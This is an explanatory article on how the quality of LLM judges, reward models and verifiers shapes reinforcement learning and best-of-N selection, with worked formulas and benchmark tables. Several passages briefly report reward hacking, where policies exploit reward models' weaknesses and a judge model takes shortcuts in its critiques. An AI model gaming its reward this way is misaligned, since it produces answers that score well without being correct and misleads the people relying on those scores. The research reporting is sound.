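# How the quality of LLM judges and verifiers affects model training and inference-time compute

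## What judges and verifiers do, and why their quality matters

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token partly at random. A user who asks the same question twice can therefore get one right answer and one wrong one. Developers use this variation in training by having the model answer each question several times and adjusting it towards the better answers. Once the model is in service, they can also generate several answers and return only the best. Both uses require a way to tell better answers from worse ones. People can grade thousands of answers, but the training run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), went through more than five million. Programs and other models do most of the grading instead, and they make mistakes.

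### The policy and its evaluators

The model that produces the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. For example, a chatbot that drafts a reply to a customer's complaint is a policy, and several kinds of evaluator might grade its drafts.

A *reward model* is a trained model that scores an answer with a single number, such as 1.8 or −0.3. It usually learns to score from people's choices between pairs of answers. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an answer or compares it with another, often after written reasoning. Given two summaries of the same meeting, it might write that one leaves out the budget decision and pick the other. Some judges use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that one prompt. A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer for correctness,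 such as a unit test that runs a sorting function on a shuffled list, a script that compares a sum with the answer key, or a proof checker. A model can also be a verifier, so the categories overlap. Most evaluators assess the finished answer, but a *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution.

A single training pipeline can combine all of these. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1 using fixed rules and test cases. For general helpfulness, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the pairs, judging each one four times with the order of the answers randomised. Errors in those labels could pass into the reward model and then into the policy.

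### Where an evaluator acts

In training, the evaluator supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard method. People write good answers, and the model being trained, called the policy, learns to imitate them. People then compare the policy's own outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps that last stage but replaces the reward model with a check for correctness. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, an answer received 10 points if a program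 found it correct and 0 otherwise.

How a reward changes the policy depends on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the one DeepSeek used, scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score of answer i, its *advantage*, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic problem four times and the verifier accepts two of the answers, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted answers an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1. (If we computed the standard deviation by dividing by one fewer than the number of answers, the advantages would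 be about ±0.87.) The update then makes the tokens in the accepted answers more likely and those in the rejected answers less likely.

If one of the two accepted answers was wrong, a perfect verifier would have given rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer would then have had an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. The false acceptance turns a mild push away from a wrong answer into a push towards it, and weakens the push towards the right one. The formula contains no check for such mistakes. If the verifier gives all four answers the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal for the policy.

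At inference, the evaluator selects among the policy's outputs, and the policy does not change. The simplest method is *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and returns the one the evaluator prefers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) treats this as a mild form of optimisation that needs no training. Like training, selection shifts the returned answers towards whatever scores well. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) writes the chance of success as the probability that the candidates include a correct answer multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects it if they do. Drawing more samples raises the first probability. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) similarly argues that sampling can show that better answers are within the model's reach, but only a reliable selector can turn them into better results.

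Evaluators have other uses that blur this division. *VeriFine* (2026) mentions filtering noisy examples out of the training data, which is selection done for training.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

Learned evaluators were in use before chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of video clips a second or two long, and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. By 2020 researchers were using the approach to train language models to summarise text. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge correctness instead. They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, trained a verifier to predict whether a solution was right, and had it rank 100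 sampled solutions per problem, which helped about as much as making the policy thirty times larger. A year later Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of their RLHF-trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in 2024, and in early 2025 DeepSeek reported that training with only rule-based rewards raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

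### Measuring an evaluator

Researchers measure a verifier's quality by comparing its verdicts with those of a *gold judge*, such as human experts, a full answer key or a much stronger model, which they treat as the truth. Suppose a gold judge finds 40 of a policy's 100 answers correct, and a cheaper verifier grades the same 100.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 36 | 12 | 48 |
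| Verifier rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. The *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of correct answers it rejects, is the remaining 0.10. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 0.20. *Youden's index* (J) is TPR minus FPR, here 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that decides by coin toss, since it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

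Of the 48 accepted answers, 36 are correct, so a user who receives one at random has a 75% chance of getting a correct answer, up from 40% without the verifier. Drawing more answers of the same mix will never raise that chance above 75%, a limit called the *precision ceiling*. The ceiling depends on the questions as well as the verifier. If only 10 of the 100 answers had been correct, a verifier with the same error rates would have accepted 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two in three accepted answers would be wrong.

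*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. It depends on the policy and the number of tries, and equals 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ if each answer is independently correct with probability p. Using an average success rate for p overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage after ten tries. Iyengar put the real figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

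*KL divergence* measures how far optimisation has moved a policy from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. If a policy used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training objectives commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward as a penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty a policy may drift far from its starting point and score well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, which is called *reward hacking*. *Over-optimisation* is the wider term for pushing an imperfect score until true quality levels off or falls. *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation even with programmatic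 checks, as average scores across all benchmarks typically fell when its developers loosened the penalty.

### The argument and what would count against it

Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?*, an online reference book, that the more verifiable a task is, the more it can be improved. The reasoning behind claims like this has four steps.

1. Sampling often produces a good answer, even when the policy's typical answer is bad.
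2. Only the evaluator decides which answer the user receives or training reinforces.
3. Optimisation therefore follows the evaluator, errors included.
4. So the evaluator's quality limits what reinforcement learning, best-of-N sampling and search can gain.

The case for sampling is strong when the policy has some ability at the task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a coding model on a set of real software issues. The share with at least one working fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. A much weaker model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. But coverage can also stay near zero at any practical N, which is evidence against the premise. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so even an ideal verifier would have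 had no correct solution to select.

At inference, the evaluator alone decides the outcome almost by construction, but experiments show that this is not quite true of training. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses a second language model to supply the reward without any labelled answers. The experiment kept a small policy fixed and varied the second model across eight conditions, one of which used a network with random weights. Training against the random network still produced a policy that beat the original in 55.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The paper also cites earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics models. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning evidently does not come from the information in the reward. Every real verifier did better than the random one, though, and the gains generally grew with the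 verifier's size. Measuring how much a judge contributed to an improvement therefore requires a random-reward control.

The mistakes of real evaluators have a pattern, so optimisation can follow them too. Random mistakes might largely cancel out over many answers, and a policy that kept improving under a noisy verifier would count against the third premise. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Selecting the answers that evaluators score highly then favours wrong answers like these. When Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier rank more solutions, results improved up to 400 per problem and then declined, which they attributed to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks for a related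 reason, having seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

The evidence that verifier quality matters is clearest at inference. Brown and colleagues sampled at least one correct answer for 98% of MATH problems, but their best selection method returned a correct answer for only 41%. The evidence from training is thinner. *LongR* (2026), on reasoning over long documents, reports that replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier with a 4-billion-parameter one raised the trained model's overall score from 34.59 to 36.23. A 32-billion-parameter verifier added only another 0.6. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy trains on unlabelled problems, using the answer that wins a weighted vote as the answer key. A verifier that runs code determines the weight of each vote. Enlarging this verifier from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters improved results by less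 than one point on each of three mathematics benchmarks. According to the same paper, a verifier with barely any coding ability can make the answer key less stable than a plain majority vote would.

Both experiments varied size, which is only a proxy for accuracy, but they suggest that the conclusion holds only up to a point. A bad enough evaluator holds the policy back or harms it, but once the evaluator is adequate for the task, something else may be the bottleneck, and improving the evaluator further helps little. Reward models with strong benchmark results also do not necessarily produce better policies, as *Tulu 3* notes. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a policy that gains as much from a judge with a low Youden's index as from one with a high index, after subtracting the gains from random rewards.

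All of this assumes that checking is often easier than producing. Otherwise, building an evaluator good enough to improve a policy would be as hard as building the better policy directly. Cobbe and colleagues say that verification is generally the simpler task, and Liu and colleagues observe that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Anyone can recognise a backflip, for example, but few could demonstrate one by steering a robot's joints. Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that checking can also be harder than producing. A model can write a fluent biography of a minor historical figure in seconds, while a reader may need days in an archive to check it. If evaluators err as often as the policy on a task, that would be evidence against the assumption for that task.

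Even in school mathematics, the evidence on whether checking is easier than solving is ambiguous. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This could mean that checking takes less capacity, but they suggested that the verifier often uses fairly coarse heuristics to separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

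## How stronger judges are built

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 read a solution and returned the probability that it was correct, without writing out any reasoning. Many newer judges reason in writing before they grade an answer. Models that only output a score have also improved, and on some tasks they still beat judges that reason.

### Scalar reward models

The reward models used in RLHF are usually *scalar*: they return their score in one pass without writing any text, which makes them fast. The standard objective for training them on pairs of answers, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), comes from a model of pairwise comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

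P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training tries to minimise the *Bradley-Terry loss*:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores one reply at 1.8 and another at −0.3, and a person prefers the first. The gap of 2.1 corresponds to a probability of 89% for that choice, so the loss is about 0.12. If the person had preferred the second reply, the probability of that choice would have been 11% and the loss about 2.2.

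Each update pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.11 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the push fades once the model ranks a pair correctly and with confidence. A pair whose label contradicts a confident ranking gets a push about eight times as large, which helps if the ranking was wrong but does harm if the label was wrong.

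The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 1.8 on one prompt need not mean the same as 1.8 on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits. The formula does not allow for ties, and it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which is not always true of people. It also combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number.

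When the labels mark answers as correct or wrong, developers can train a classifier instead. It outputs the probability r that an answer is correct, and the loss is −ln r for a correct answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was this kind of classifier.

Better data has kept scalar models competitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them, combining human supervision with human-guided LLM judges. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model outscored the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks.

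### Prompted judges

The quickest way to get a judge that reasons is to prompt an existing language model with the question, one or more answers, grading instructions and sometimes a reference solution. This involves no extra training, so the quality of its judgments depends heavily on the model.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs as judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the right answer 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so 65.7% of the time. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reached 87.0% on the same benchmark when prompted as a judge.

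Clearer criteria can help a judge if they are the right ones. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek had GPT-4o write its own grading principles for each question before scoring the answers. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When it used only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%, and the same filtered principles raised the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-2-27B from 59.1% to 68.0%. This filtering requires the correct verdicts, so it can't be used on new questions, but the results suggested that a judge might be trained to write better principles.

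### Generative verifiers

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) treats grading as ordinary text prediction. The verifier reads a problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token. This version did about as well as a classifier, or slightly better. Training the verifier to write out a check of the solution before answering yes or no produced larger gains.

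One of their examples comes from GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. A man cancels a $60 cable subscription. He pays $10 for one streaming service and takes two more that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The candidate solution left out the word "each", so it counted $8 for the two services and calculated a saving of $42 instead of $34. A classifier scored this solution at 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct cost of the two services, $16, and scored the solution at 0.0015.

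Training the verifier to do this required examples of written checks. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those that ended in the right verdict. That filter alone is weak, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote and removed the reference before training the verifier.

In best-of-N tests, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% on two algorithmic tasks (sorting words and joining their last letters) and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. On the much harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 28% to 44.6% with a verifier trained only on school problems. These results are from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old.

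The lower figure in each case is the policy's success rate without selection, so the gains combine the benefit of choosing among samples with the benefit of this particular verifier. Results on another benchmark, MMLU, help to separate the two. On college mathematics, single answers were right 47.6% of the time. Selecting answers with a classifier raised this to 53.0%, and selecting them with the generative verifier raised it to 56.1%, so the generative verifier's advantage over the classifier was about a third of the total gain. On elementary and high-school mathematics, this share was only about a twentieth.

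### Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning

A verifier trained to imitate written checks learns the kinds of check in its examples. In 2025 several groups began to train judges in the same way as reasoning models, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes its own reasoning, and the algorithm rewards it if its verdict matches a known label.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, takes a question and any number of answers. It writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on sampled judgments that had reached the right verdict, leaving out questions that proved too easy. For some of this data they had told the model which answer was best, and it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. They then trained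 it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without giving this hint. The reward was +1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

They also trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the same base on the compatible part of the same data. The averages across benchmarks were close, at 69.9 for the reasoning judge and 68.6 for the scalar model. The reasoning judge won by 69.0 to 57.9 on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. But the scalar model won by 66.7 to 59.8 on PPE Correctness, so writing a critique does not by itself make a judge better at spotting wrong answers.

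J1 is a judge model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 22,000 pairs, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness, up from 65.7% before training. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, scored 70.2% after learning from the same pairs by a method that does not generate new judgments during training, so reinforcement learning added less than three points over that method. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, scored 76.5%.

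J1 often writes its own reference answer and compares the candidates with it. Xu and colleagues avoided this in their judges, called FARE. They argue that a wrong reference can mislead a judge, and that writing a reference requires solving the problem, which is harder than checking an answer. We can't tell from the two sets of results which approach is better, because the judges also differ in base model and training data.

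FARE relied on more data and a simpler method. Xu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million training samples covering five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and giving a rating. For each sample, the current model wrote four judgments. They kept one correct judgment, chosen at random, or discarded the sample if all four were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the judgments they kept and repeated this with new samples.

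FARE-20B scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult comparisons, compared with 60.0% for the largest J1. But the model it started from, gpt-oss-20B, already scored 59.4%, and GPT-5 scored 84.9% with only a prompt. Training improved FARE-20B more at finding faulty steps in mathematics, where its score on the ProcessBench benchmark rose from 73.9 to 84.4, level with GPT-5. A policy trained with FARE-20B supplying the reward scored 14.1% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a string-matching checker.

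By 2026 one aim was to get frontier-level judgment from a very small model. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to choose between computer programs. Unit tests supplied the labels, but most of the available data came from older, easier problems and from weaker policies than those the judge would face. Their remedy was to learn how much each part of the old data should count:

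1. The judge takes one training step on the old data, using the current weights.
2. The algorithm measures the judge's loss on a small separate set of newer or harder problems, with programs from stronger policies.
3. It raises the weight of old samples that pushed the judge in a direction that lowers this loss, and reduces the weight of those that pushed the other way.

The size of the change in step 3 also depends on how much the judge can still learn from a sample. Under GRPO, this factor is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of choosing a working program. The factor is 0.5 when the judge is guessing and about 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time, so easy problems have little effect on training.

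The test used 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Over ten runs, learned weights raised the share of problems solved from 83.4% to 84.7%, and from 69.0% to 71.6% on hard problems. Simply adding the newer problems to the training data did not help. In a single run, JURIST matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, at 73.8%, and cost $0.23 compared with $106.48 for Sonnet. Sonnet solved more problems overall, 86.3% against 84.7%, a difference of two problems. On 63.4% of the problems, every candidate program worked, so the choice of judge could not matter. On problems where some candidates worked and some failed, JURIST picked a working one 90.2% of the time, against 53.2% for a random choice.

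Qin and colleagues also tested other judges on programs from four policies. The programs JURIST chose solved 58.0% of problems on average, compared with 53.0% for programs chosen at random. The small scalar model from Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 56.9%, higher than the 55.6% for a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning judge.

### Verifiers that read all candidates together

A judge given one or two answers at a time cannot use evidence from the rest of the sample. If 50 of 64 solutions reach the same answer by similar routes, that is evidence about each of them. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a verifier that uses this evidence. Its input is the internal numerical states that the policy produced while writing its final answers, rather than the text itself. A single layer combines the states from all the candidates,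 and the verifier returns a probability that each candidate is correct. It was trained on labels based on an answer key.

With 64 candidates per problem from AMC12, a mathematics competition, this verifier chose a correct answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. When Kim and colleagues trained the same design on one candidate at a time, it did no better than a much simpler scorer, so the improvement came from processing the candidates together. The advantage was clear only with 16 or more candidates, and they tested only mathematics. The method also needs access to the policy's internal states, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. In return, it judges 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a judge that writes its reasoning.

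Judges that read text can also consider all the candidates together. A version of JURIST that picks from the full list in one judgment solved 57.7% of problems, nearly as many as the pairwise version, with a seventh of the judgments. The gap was larger on hard problems, where it solved 37.1% and the pairwise version solved 38.9%.

### Where the labels come from

Human comparisons are expensive, and a judge trained on cheaper labels from language models can learn the errors in those labels. Two other methods produce pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance.

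One way to create training pairs for a judge is to make an answer worse on purpose. For 17,000 of the pairs used to train J1, Whitehouse and colleagues took real requests to a chatbot and had a language model alter each request and answer the altered version. They used that answer as the worse one for the original request. Xu and colleagues inserted errors, such as an extra argument, into correct function calls. The weakness of this method is that the judge trains on artificial errors, which may differ from those that policies produce.

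Another way to label training data for a judge is to sample answers to questions with known solutions and mark each answer right or wrong. Xu and colleagues did this with 12 models from six families, taking up to 20 answers per question. For code, unit tests can check the answers. The labels are only as accurate as the check that produces them. Venktesh V and colleagues point out that a simple rule may fail to recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. The judge would then train on a correct answer labelled wrong.

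Checkable labels let a program compare millions of a judge's verdicts with the answer key, which reinforcement learning and the filtering of written judgments both require. They also allow a judge to outperform the model that wrote its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2 to 9 billion parameters on checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the verifiers selected GSM8K solutions better than Gemini did when prompted as a judge. This is presumably in part because filtering against the answer key had removed many of Gemini's mistakes from the training data.

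It is less certain how far the skill carries over to matters of taste. Training the 70-billion-parameter J1 added 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but only 0.4 points on pairs labelled by human preference (from 65.9% to 66.3%). The 8-billion-parameter version gained about four points on both.

### Known biases and their remedies

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge the same pair of answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. They also report how often the judge is right in both orders, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing. The figures below are from Whitehouse and colleagues' tests of 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness.

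| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing pairs, untrained | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1, trained on both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1, scoring each answer separately | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Rewarding consistency reduced the flips but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Scoring each answer separately removes order bias, but two answers can then receive the same score, and the last row counts those ties. A larger model reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The 70-billion-parameter J1 still changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs. Developers who cannot retrain a judge can run it in both orders and accept only verdicts that agree, or shuffle the answers between repeated judgments, as Liu and colleagues did.

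*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes it to the comparisons that reward models learn from, because a longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. A direct test is to give the judge pairs in which the shorter answer is better and see how far its accuracy falls. RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 4,000 samples, tests resistance to misleading style more broadly. Training raised the RM-Bench score of the 8-billion-parameter judge in J1 from 54.0% to 73.4%, though some of that gain must reflect better judgment of content. The usual remedies are to penalize length during training or to balance the pairs so that length does not predict the winner. Too large a penalty makes the judge favor short answers even when a question needs a long one.

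Judges may also prefer answers in their own style, which researchers call *self-preference*. A strong model's answers may really be better than its rivals', so measuring the bias requires a gold judge. The bias is how much more often a model chooses its own answers than the gold judge chooses them. One precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the policy. Another is to train the judge on answers from many models, as Xu and colleagues did, although their benchmarks do not isolate the effect on self-preference. The bias probably matters less in best-of-N than in comparisons between different models, because best-of-N candidates usually all come from one policy and share much of its style.

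## Choosing the best of many samples with an imperfect verifier

The simplest way to use a verifier at inference is to sample several answers, discard those it rejects and return one of the rest. How often this gives a correct answer depends on the policy's success rate, the verifier's error rates and the number of samples.

### Returning a random accepted answer

Suppose each sampled answer to a question is independently correct with probability p. A single sample is both correct and accepted with probability

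a = TPR × p

and it is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability

s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

The system draws N samples and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. The verifier accepts at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and any accepted answer is correct with probability a/s. Iyengar proves that the success rate is the product of the two:

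success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling.

If a task has p = 0.3 and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, then a = 0.27, s = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, and the ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. Ten samples contain a correct answer 97% of the time, but the system returns a correct one only 78% of the time, and more samples can add only about one percentage point. The table compares this task with a harder one, keeping the TPR at 0.9.

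| | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3: coverage | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 0.3: success, FPR 0.1 | 27% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| p = 0.3: success, FPR 0.01 | 27% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| p = 0.05: coverage | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| p = 0.05: success, FPR 0.1 | 4.5% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| p = 0.05: success, FPR 0.01 | 4.5% | 35% | 82% | 83% |

With one sample, the verifier slightly lowers the share of correct answers, because it rejects a tenth of them and the system has no other sample to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Filtering single attempts through an LLM verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

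False acceptances have little effect when the number of samples, N, is small. They can lower the success rate by at most N × FPR, where FPR is the verifier's false positive rate. With five samples and an FPR of 0.01, they lower it by at most five percentage points. A developer who tests a verifier with only a few samples per problem could therefore mistake it for a nearly perfect one.

### Why hard tasks have the lowest ceilings

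The ceiling is easier to understand as odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

When a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct increase ninefold. If p = 0.3, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a 79% chance. If p = 0.05, they rise from 1:19 to 9:19, which is only a 32% chance. A hundred samples on the harder task will almost always include a correct answer, but the system will still return a wrong one about two times in three.

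Reducing the FPR from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling by 50 points on the task with p = 0.05 and 18 points on the task with p = 0.3. If p were 0.8, the gain would be about two points. Verifier quality therefore matters most on hard tasks, where developers also have the most reason to draw many samples.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which lowers the ceiling further. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.75 and half have p = 0.05, so that 40% of all answers are correct. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, 75% of the accepted answers across all questions are correct. But a system has to answer every question, and its ceiling is 93% on the easy questions and 19% on the hard ones, for an average of 56%. The pooled figure overstates the ceiling because most accepted answers come from the easy questions.

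*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested best-of-32 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The policy had about a billion parameters and solved 20.9% of problems with one sample. The experiment flipped a random share of a perfect verifier's verdicts.

| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
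| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

Flipping 10% of verdicts gives a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. With these rates, the formula would predict about 70% if every problem were equally hard. The measured 53.1% is consistent with a benchmark that has many problems the policy rarely solves. A verifier with 90% accuracy beat a simple vote by less than eight points, and one with 70% accuracy did much worse than the vote.

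### False positives matter more than false negatives

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR. A verifier that accepts half as many correct and half as many wrong answers has the same ceiling, but the system needs more samples to reach it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling until the verifier accepts an answer takes 1/s samples on average, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given sample. In the examples with an FPR of 0.1, that is about three samples when p = 0.3 and seven when p = 0.05.

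They also express the shortfall from perfect selection in terms of Youden's index. Rearranged, their result gives the ceiling as

a/s = p + p(1 − p) × J/s

If J is zero, selection adds nothing to the policy's own success rate. Among verifiers that accept the same share of answers, the gain is proportional to J. When verifiers accept different shares, one with a higher J can have a lower ceiling. At p = 0.3, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a J of 0.80 and a ceiling of 79%. A stricter one with a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.01 has a J of 0.44 but a ceiling of 95%. The stricter verifier does worse with up to 11 samples, because it often rejects all of them, and better with 12 or more.

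Many verifiers return a score, so a developer can adjust how strict they are by changing the acceptance threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's method for planning budgets used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

### Returning the top-scoring answer

Best-of-N usually picks the highest-scoring answer without applying a threshold. As N grows, the chosen answer's score gets closer to the top of the range, so accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the share among all the answers a threshold would accept.

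Two hypothetical judges give every answer a score of 10, 8 or 5. Both give at least 8 to 90% of correct answers and to 10% of wrong ones, so with a threshold of 8 they have the same error rates. They differ only in how they score the wrong answers that pass. The success rates below assume p = 0.3 and a random choice between tied answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers scoring 10 / 8 / 5 | 30% / 60% / 10% | 30% / 60% / 10% |
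| Wrong answers scoring 10 / 8 / 5 | 1% / 9% / 90% | 10% / 0% / 90% |
| Success with 2 samples | 47% | 46% |
| Success with 7 samples | 80% | 64% |
| Success with 100 samples | 93% | 56% |

Judge B gives a 10 to every wrong answer that passes. This hardly matters with a few samples, because the best score in the batch is often an 8. With 100 samples, at least one answer nearly always gets a 10, and 44% of the answers that Judge B scores 10 are wrong.

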